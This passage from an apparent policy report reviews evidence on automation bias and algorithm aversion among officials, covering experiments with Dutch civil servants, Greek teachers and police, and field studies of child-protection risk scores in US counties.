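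Other evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when they had less time, and another in which they relied on it less. Time pressure strengthened anchoring when people used AI to predict students' performance, but a study of consumers' price judgments found no such effect. One explanation may be that hurried people use an aid if it saves them work and ignore it if it gives them something else to read. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a long queue of cases, because a reviewer with a queue can choose which cases to hurry.

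### Faith in machines

People may also accept an output because they think computers are more competent or objective than humans. In one 2019 experiment, Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then gave them all the same advice. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. The preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

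Such trust is reasonable when the algorithm really is better, but in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested guidance that was no better than chance. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or humans. The guidance was right half the time, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring it. Among those with AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart, whereas general trust in people made no difference among those with human guidance.

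Beck and colleagues found a similar pattern. A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with favourable attitudes missed more of the planted errors. Sceptics made more needless corrections but were more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. In both studies the researchers only measured attitudes, so something else about sceptical people could explain the results.

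An agency should hesitate before it recruits sceptics on this evidence, because most of the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and scepticism that helps with an inaccurate tool can do harm with an accurate one. Suppose, with invented rates, that a sceptic catches 70 percent of errors and overturns 30 percent of right outputs, while an enthusiast catches 60 percent and overturns 20 percent. If 400 of 700 outputs are wrong, the same proportion as in the experiment, the sceptic makes 210 mistakes and the enthusiast 220. If 50 of 1,000 are wrong, the sceptic makes 300 mistakes and the enthusiast 210.

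### A feeling of shared responsibility

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, used the term "moral buffer" for the distance that a computer can put between people and the consequences of their decisions. If the computer seems to be in charge, its user may feel less responsible for what happens. One of her examples was hospital software that estimates a patient's chance of dying. Its users might feel that the computer made the decision to end treatment. An official who stops a benefit because the system flagged it may feel a similar distance.

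The idea that people check less because the computer makes them feel less responsible is plausible, but it has less direct support than the other explanations. In the most relevant experiment, published in 2000 as a follow-up to their flight study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants showed less automation bias. The result suggests that this kind of accountability reduces the bias, but it does not prove that the computer had made the other participants feel less responsible, because people who expect to justify their decisions may simply try harder.

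### When people distrust the machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment or another person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in 2015, after experiments in which participants could earn money by relying on accurate forecasts. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not. This held even for those who had seen the model do better than a human. Participants seemed less forgiving of an algorithm's errors than of a person's.

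Aversion therefore depends partly on whether people see the errors. Fraud officers discover false flags when they investigate them, but rating specialists may never learn that a summary was faulty. Two tools with the same error rate could thus lead to aversion in one office and over-reliance in another.

People also tend to follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, according to work by Lee and Moray cited by Rosbach and colleagues. An official is therefore more likely to defer on an unfamiliar rule than on a question that comes up every day. Reliance also varies with knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those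 who knew most.

Aversion can sometimes compensate for the other causes. In Dell'Acqua's model, reviewers who underestimate a tool check more of its outputs, so the final decisions improve. This result assumes that a check always finds the right answer. Real reviewers make mistakes when they check, as the recruiters with the near-perfect tool did. They were told that its recommendations were correct in more than 99 percent of cases, yet they followed only about 85 percent of them, and rejecting the rest caused nearly all of their loss in accuracy.

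### Whether experience protects

Experienced people often rely on machines less, but they are not always better at recognising when a machine is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it.

In the pathology study, experts with more than 15 years of experience gave the AI less weight than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that giving the AI less weight could also lead experienced pathologists to ignore good advice. Logg, Minson and Moore saw this happen among national security professionals who made forecasts for a living. The professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

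In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters' independence helped when the tool needed correcting but limited their gains when it did not. Compared with similar recruiters who had no tool, those with considerable experience gained about 3 percentage points of accuracy from the weaker tool, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the near-perfect tool, the experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the others 17. These comparisons split the sample into small groups, so the estimates are less certain.

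Experience probably protects reviewers most when it helps them recognise a particular kind of error. A specialist who knows that the software often misses readings taken on the same day can check for them, but years of service without that knowledge may only make a reviewer more willing to disagree. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists felt more confident with the AI's help, and that their confidence in an AI-assisted estimate was higher when they had relied more heavily on the AI.

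## What do experiments with public employees find?

Few researchers have tested automation bias on public employees. Their results seem to conflict, but differences in the tasks they set explain much of the conflict. Dutch civil servants were less likely to follow a score from an algorithm than the same score from human experts. Greek teachers who reviewed an overly harsh mark corrected less of the error when they thought an AI had proposed the mark. Dutch police officers trusted an AI more when its recommendation matched their own judgment.

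### A score that contradicts a written evaluation

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. All participants read that the score was 95 percent accurate. Half read that an algorithm had produced it, and half that consultants had.

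The three scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 always had a positive or mixed evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a negative one. Participants therefore had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation.

The researchers ran the experiment twice with citizens in early 2020 and once with civil servants in February 2021. Citizens are relevant because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. The civil servants came from ministries, municipalities, water boards, the police and other bodies. The table shows how many participants followed the score by dismissing the teacher who scored 4.

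| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants in every group dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation instead. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the experts (11.1 percent and 10.5 percent in the two citizen samples combined). Given the sample size, the algorithm's true effect could range from about 2 percentage points fewer followers to 4 points more. The data therefore rule out a large preference for the algorithm in this task but are consistent with a small one.

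The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts, although the comparison rests on only 32 people against 59. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the gap to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of algorithm use in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the experts, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's explanation, but a difference is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

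### A wrong mark that teachers could check

The school-board task had no correct answer, so it could not show whether participants had made a mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a task that had one. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise in their own subject that had a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The screen showed which of the student's five answers were right. In one version four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the 5, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

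In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the average distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22 percent (p = 0.003).

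The label does not account for most of the remaining error. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off, so teachers in both groups removed only about half of the error, even though they could see that four of the five answers were right. Some may have anchored on the 5, and others may be strict markers. The experiment had no group that marked the exercise unaided, so it cannot show how much the proposed mark itself mattered.

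In the lenient version, the average gap was 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the human one, which is not a significant difference. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude, on its own, an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them. If benefit caseworkers behaved like these teachers, they would let an AI's wrongful refusals stand more often than a colleague's, but would not do the same for wrongful awards.

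Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent. Teachers rated the marker's ability, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 73 percent of the label's effect in the harsh version. But teachers gave the ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those choices. They also rated the AI as less able than the human in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

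The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let an AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5), but this evidently did not stop them from deferring to a particular mark.

### Advice that fits a prior belief

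Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also used the school-board task to test selective adherence. In study 2, they gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 percent dismissed her when she had a Dutch name and 12.3 percent when she was called El Amrani. In study 3, the researchers repeated the test with 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent. The table shows the results separately for each source of the score.

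| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

The result for citizens is often relevant to debates about biased algorithms, but it is fragile. It is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned because they expected a difference in that direction. It is no longer significant when they exclude people who had not read the task properly. The researchers had also expected an algorithm to make the problem worse, because people might feel permitted to act on a prejudice if the algorithm seemed neutral. But the name made a difference of only 1 percentage point when the score came from the algorithm,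 compared with almost 7 points when it came from experts, though the gap between these two effects could be due to chance.

The design also cannot separate ordinary discrimination from selective adherence, because only the teacher with the lowest score was ever called El Amrani. A participant who would have dismissed a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score would make the same choice as one who believed the low score more readily because of her name. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to give El Amrani a high score in some versions.

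Experiments by Green and Chen in 2019, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite, come closer to separating an algorithm's influence from a general tendency to judge Black defendants more harshly. Laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk assessment. Those who saw the assessment followed it more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. The predictions made without the algorithm help to separate the two influences because the general tendency would show up in them too.

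The civil servants in study 3 were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score when she had a Moroccan name (5.0 percent against 8.3 percent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that professional training had freed the civil servants of prejudice, because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated officials. They think participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly as the invitation came from a panel linked to the government, but they favour the explanation that the benefits scandal had made officials genuinely more alert to discrimination. These last two explanations would produce the same answers, so the data cannot show which is right. The survey was also run only once, a month after the government fell over the scandal, so it cannot show how long the effect lasted.

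A prior belief can also come from experience on the job, and relying on it may then be sensible. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers three short scenarios in which suspects were fleeing a crime. The officers chose between two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI recommended one of them. In an ATM robbery, for example, one place was next to a motorway entrance, where officers expect robbers in a fast car to go. The officers' average trust in the AI was about 5.3 on a seven-point scale when its recommendation fitted such professional knowledge and 4.9 when it did not. A short explanation of the recommendation made no significant difference.

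Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" recommendations that fit their judgment, but their evidence is stronger for trusting than for following. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, but the link was weak. By the paper's estimates, the difference in trust between fitting and unfitting advice would change how often officers followed the AI by only about 2 percentage points. Officers who chose the motorway entrance may also have gone there without the recommendation. The study included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown this, but the researchers left it out of the published analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

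The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether reviewers stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were not officials, but hiring and lending resemble many public decisions about individuals. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

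About a third of the professionals decided without help. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told both AI groups which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals were just as likely to follow one AI as the other, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones, and some professionals overrode the fair AI in line with these preferences.

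The professionals let some discriminatory recommendations through and rejected some fair ones. But their choices matched the preferences they had stated beforehand about as closely with an AI as without one, so the AI did not make their own prejudices more influential.

The centre's summaries emphasise different findings. The EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that overseers were as likely to follow unfair AI as fair AI, and that oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. An EU Policy Lab (2024) post about the same project reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both can be true, because overseers may have followed the fair and unfair AI equally often but followed neither very much. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

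### Why the results differ

All these experiments gave participants the information they needed for a decision, without requiring them to search for it. The school-board members saw the personnel officer's evaluation next to the score, and the Greek teachers saw which answers were right. The specialist in the blood-pressure claim, by contrast, had to search two record systems to discover that a reading was missing. A reviewer who does not search never sees the kind of contradiction that the Dutch participants handled well. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how often officials accept wrong outputs at work.

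Seeing the evidence did not fully protect the Greek teachers from the algorithm's influence, however. One reason may be that they could compromise by raising a 5 to a 6 or 7, whereas school-board members had to choose which of three teachers to dismiss. An algorithm might slightly influence nearly everyone, which would shift the average mark but seldom change which teacher a board member dismissed.

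The group given the human label in Goulas and colleagues' experiment shows that most of the average gap of 1.58 points would also have arisen with a human adviser. Without that group, the gap might have looked like strong evidence of automation bias. The comparison matters to psychologists who want to know whether machines have a special influence. An agency has more reason to care about the whole gap, because an unfair mark harms a student just as much if the teacher would also have believed a colleague. The police and Joint Research Centre experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people would have treated a colleague's recommendations in the same way.

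The participants also differed in how well they knew the task. Greek teachers marked work in their own subject, and police officers dealt with a situation they knew from training. Few of the Dutch civil servants had probably ever decided on teachers' contracts, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc deliberately chose a task that needed no specialist knowledge. Study 3 therefore tested officials' general response to an algorithm, without the knowledge or habits they have in their own jobs.

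*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports the idea that expertise affects automation bias. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias, and the four that did not all used domain experts on tasks that matched their work. Where studies with such experts did find automation bias, the evidence was much weaker than in studies with online workers. The survey suggests that many online workers had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. Expertise and motivation are hard to separate here, because the experts also had a reason to care about the task.

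Future army officers also did better than the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to the public. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. West Point teaches cadets about AI and decision-making, which may explain the difference, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible.

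Little was at stake in most of these experiments. No real teacher lost a contract in the Dutch studies, and the Greek researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, regardless of how accurately the teacher had marked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could earn money by choosing productive or trustworthy applicants, but not by treating applicants fairly. The generic AI also fitted the applicants' results better than the fair one (about 91 percent accuracy against 85 percent), so following it could have benefited the professionals financially. Stakes make people try harder at whatever is rewarded, which may not be what the reviewer is supposed to protect.

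The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. None of these experiments reproduced the accountability of an official who must sign a decision and may have to defend it on appeal.

### Do the Dutch studies refute automation bias?

Selten and colleagues concluded from their results that automation bias appears to be less of a risk in frontline public work than in other automated fields, and noted that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's findings were consistent with this. The school-board experiments support this view well. Their 2,854 participants, including a large group of working civil servants, showed no preference for the algorithm in any of the three samples. This is strong evidence against the claim that officials automatically obey a computer even when they see evidence that contradicts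 it.

But participants in the school-board task had no further evidence to search for, so the task could not show whether officials let an output replace their own search. It also could not produce errors of omission, because the algorithm gave every teacher a score.

The roughly nine in ten participants who rejected the score may have exercised sound judgment, or they may have relied too little on a good tool. They had read that the score was 95 percent accurate but knew nothing about the accuracy of the personnel officer's evaluations, so anyone who believed that figure had a good reason to dismiss the teacher with a score of 4.

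Each participant also made only one decision, with a tool they had never used. The flight-simulation experiments suggest that people become complacent during a long run of correct outputs, so a single decision is a poor test of what happens after months in the job. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc similarly warn that it is "too soon to rule out" undue deference, because officials may become less sceptical as they gain experience with systems that perform well. They call for experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly.

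A more demanding version of their experiment would give officials a long series of personnel files in which the score was nearly always right, with each written evaluation in a separate document. The researchers could then record how often officials opened these documents, and whether they still did so by the fiftieth file. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos have registered a related study, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), which tests whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

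## How do officials use risk scores in real cases?

The best evidence on real cases comes from US child protection, where several counties have let researchers study their decisions. Officials there rarely followed a risk score blindly. The clearest hint of automation bias comes from a county where workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject certain outputs.

### The decision to investigate

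Child protection agencies in the United States respond to about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect. They cannot visit every family, so staff "screen in" the reports, known as referrals, that they will investigate and "screen out" the rest. Screening out the wrong referral can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation intrudes on a family and may stigmatise it.

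Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A call worker there knows what the caller said and can look up hundreds of items about the family in county records, such as earlier referrals and criminal history. The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. During the period researchers studied, it predicted whether each child would be placed outside the home and whether someone would report the child again. The worker saw the highest score for any child on the referral.

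If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the referral as a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The tool calculates its score from past records, so the score does not reflect the new allegation. A very serious call may concern a family with no history. A call about a family with a long history may describe nothing unlawful, and a worker can then be right to screen out the referral even if its high score is correct.

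### When the tool displayed wrong scores

A single case cannot normally prove a risk score wrong, but a technical fault in Allegheny County let researchers identify wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that database queries sometimes returned zeros for items that were in a family's records, so the tool displayed a different score from the one correct data would have produced. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. "Wrong" here means miscalculated, and a correctly calculated score could still be a poor prediction.

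Workers screened in 66 percent of all referrals that carried the mandatory flag and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. If every mistaken flag counts as a wrong output, their catch rate was 43 percent. They also screened out about a third of all flagged referrals, so their sensitivity (d′) would be only about 0.2. That figure probably understates their judgment, because some of the correctly flagged referrals may not have warranted an investigation.

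The gap between 66 and 57 percent is also uncertain. A later analysis of the same period counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases. With so few cases, an observed rate of 57 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 42 to 71 percent.

The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of the referrals that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Their choices seem to have been sound, since after investigation the county offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 percent of those in the second. When a referral should have carried the flag, workers were also about equally likely to screen it in whatever score they saw.

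The workers may not have noticed the fault. They may have responded to the call and the records as they would have without a tool. Either way, they still looked for evidence themselves when the score was low, and so avoided many errors of omission.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers could still open the correct records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also showed them only a score, without the data behind it. If it had displayed that data, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. The specialist in the blood-pressure claim seems to have relied on a summary sheet in this way.

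In a follow-up, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They again found that workers avoided errors of omission, but also found a slight tendency towards automation bias when a flag was wrong. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a wrong flag as without one, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 71 percent. Investigations that followed wrong flags also seemed less likely to lead to services, so some may have been unnecessary.

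With only 41 such cases, the estimate did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.02, against a threshold of 0.01). The fault also did not affect cases at random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways. Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. The flag marked a child as high risk, but it also meant that workers had to ask a supervisor before screening the case out. Some workers may have doubted the flag but screened the case in to avoid asking.

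### A randomised trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide on new referrals. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. For a randomly chosen set of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether each child would enter foster care within two years. For the other households, the screen showed no score.

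The teams didn't have to use the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. The researchers compared all children in the two groups, whether or not the team had looked at the score, and used statewide hospital records to find out what happened to them.

Children in the control group averaged 0.166 hospital visits for injuries, and those in the group with the tool averaged 0.034 fewer, a difference of 21 percent. This difference narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool, which is just significant (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index was about 0.6 percent in the group with the tool, compared with 1.5 percent in the control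 group. That result is statistically stronger, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

Teams with the tool seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children these teams selected for investigation, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The investigators did not normally know the scores, so this difference probably reflects the teams' choices. Teams with the tool did not select more families overall or more children with high scores. In both groups, teams were about as likely to select a child with a high score as one with a low score.

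Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams wrote while discussing each referral to explain how a score could help people who did not follow it. When teams had the tool, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The researchers infer that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what the new allegation meant given that history. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

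This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The changes in wording were small, and the one for siblings and custody could be due to chance (p = 0.059). A team that had seen a high score might also write "prior" more often without reasoning any differently. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any score, high or low, might have drawn attention to the family's history.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

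The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score and forbids others. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

For children in the control group, the researchers compared the algorithm's choice with the team's actual decision. Where the two agreed, the outcome was known. Where only the team chose to investigate, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm's choice was to investigate, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

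With realistic values, children did better under teams that had the tool than under the best case for the algorithm. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial does not prove that the teams would do better than the algorithm.

The researchers also considered making investigation compulsory for the highest scores. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the tool, the figure was about 0.1. This rule might have caught many endangered children before the tool was introduced, but would have added little once teams could see the scores.

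### What caseworkers say about the scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, where teams discussed 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to use the tool. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the new report and made a first assessment before looking up the score.

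Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another said middle scores were useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who later entered foster care, but the teams discussed only the score.

Caseworkers accepted an extreme score and moved on when it matched their assessment, but they usually looked for faults in the tool when a score differed from it. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old events or parental drinking, or that it could not account for a recent divorce. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.

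Many of these objections were reasonable, since the tool did leave out the new report. But the researchers never saw a caseworker question a score that matched the team's first assessment. This resembles selective adherence, with that assessment as the prior belief. If the assessment was wrong and the score supported it, nobody would have looked for the error.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team that had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and took the uncertain evidence more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already handling another referral about the same child.

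Timing may be one reason these findings seem to conflict with the trial, where the tool apparently improved decisions. Teams in the trial saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could influence their discussion, whereas Douglas County's teams had already formed a view when they saw it. Researchers also recorded the Douglas County teams soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew they were being recorded.

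### Racial disparities

A score can change which families an agency investigates even if staff often reject it. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied referrals in Allegheny County from 2010 to 2020. Before the county adopted its risk-scoring tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral for investigation if it involved a Black child rather than a White child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from the home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both effects were concentrated among high-risk referrals, which the county investigated by default.

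Fogliato and colleagues found no such change in the same county. Before the tool, workers screened in 68 percent of referrals involving Black children and 59 percent of others. Afterwards they screened in 62 and 53 percent, so the gap stayed at 9 points. The study covered only 2015 to 2017 and compared Black children with all other children. Its regression estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about 3 points in the gap, so the two studies may be compatible.

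Fogliato and colleagues also calculated that the gap would have been 15 points if the tool alone had determined the decisions. A tool that would widen a disparity on its own can still narrow it when workers make the decisions, because the tool changes only some of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found, for example, that among referrals that qualified for the mandatory flag, screening rates rose slightly more for White children than for Black children.

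### A score available only in the morning

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk-scoring tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The researchers had about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, though their main estimates use far fewer.

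The risk-scoring tool had small effects, mostly on low-risk referrals. Teams that had the score screened in fewer of these and sent more to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. The tool did not increase investigations of high-risk families overall. However, teams were more likely to investigate when a referral fell just inside the "very high" category, which the screen displayed in red, than when it fell just below. The label or colour may therefore have influenced their decisions, since the underlying risk was almost the same.

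The effects faded over time, although teams consulted the tool more often. The flight-simulation experiments might suggest the opposite, since people there became less watchful as they got used to a reliable system. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned from the tool or come to disregard it.

The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, but the researchers could not check whether a similar gap had existed earlier because they lacked reliable meeting times from that period. Vaithianathan, who also co-wrote the study of racial disparities in Allegheny County, helped develop the tool that Grimon and Mills tested, and so has an interest in how such tools perform.

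The researchers also report that a policy based on the scores would have predicted removals from the home better than the teams' decisions did. This does not prove that the teams relied on the tool too little, because their job was to decide whether a particular allegation justified an investigation. Also, children they screened out were less likely to be removed partly because nobody had investigated.

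### Judges and other officials

American judges also vary widely in how closely they follow risk scores. The large drops in jailing that supporters hoped for rarely happened, largely because judges differed so much in their compliance, according to studies by Stevenson and Doleac and others that Fogliato and colleagues review. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Bushway and colleagues studied sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when a recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

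Interviews with frontline staff also suggest that deference is uncommon. Snow found in *From satisficing to artificing* (2021) that most interviewees combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment, while some ignored it and few deferred to it. Interviews are weaker evidence than recorded decisions because people can misremember what they checked, as the pilots did.

### Why deference was low

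The four child protection settings differ in ways that help to narrow down the explanation.

| Setting | Who decides | When they see the score | Apparent influence of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | A call worker, with a supervisor's approval to screen out flagged referrals | After reviewing the allegation and records | More investigations of high-risk referrals |
| Colorado trial county | A team of about five | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating | Better choices among children with similar scores |
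| Douglas County | A team | After a first assessment | Two decisions changed |
| Western county | A team of up to four | During the meeting | Fewer investigations of low-risk referrals |

Team discussion may help, because a colleague can object when someone relies too heavily on a score. Haim and Vaithianathan think such discussion makes automation bias less of a concern in the county they studied. But Allegheny's call workers avoided many errors of omission without deciding in teams.

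Knowing what goes into a score may also help people judge when to reject it. Workers in the Colorado trial knew that the tool used only a family's history. But in Douglas County, some caseworkers had not read the training materials. Teams there wrongly assumed that the score included parents' criminal records, though they still rarely deferred to it.

All four groups knew about the new allegation, which the tool did not use. This gave them a reason to think for themselves and a legitimate ground for rejecting a score. Grimon and Mills suggest that withholding some information from an algorithm may be essential for people to add something to it. No study has tested this by giving some officials a tool that uses the new allegation and others a tool that doesn't, so it remains an inference from a few counties.

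Officials who handle large volumes of claims often have no separate source of evidence that would prompt them to doubt an AI output. In the blood-pressure claim, the summary sheet drew on the same records that the specialist was supposed to search. The "satisfied" screens at VA also show reviewers a proposed answer to the question they have to decide. A foster-care score measures something different from what the caseworker has to decide, so the caseworker has to work out what it means for the decision.

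Claims reviewers also have less time and usually work alone. A team of five that spends 12 minutes on a referral, about the average in Douglas County, uses an hour of staff time. A claims reviewer who approves 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

The findings apply best to officials who interview a claimant or gather new evidence after receiving a score, such as an investigator following up a fraud flag. They are much weaker evidence about a reviewer who has only the file the software has already processed. Officials who received Allegheny's mandatory flag were closest to that reviewer's position, because the flag proposed a particular action and rejecting it took more work than accepting it.

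## How do working conditions turn review into a formality?

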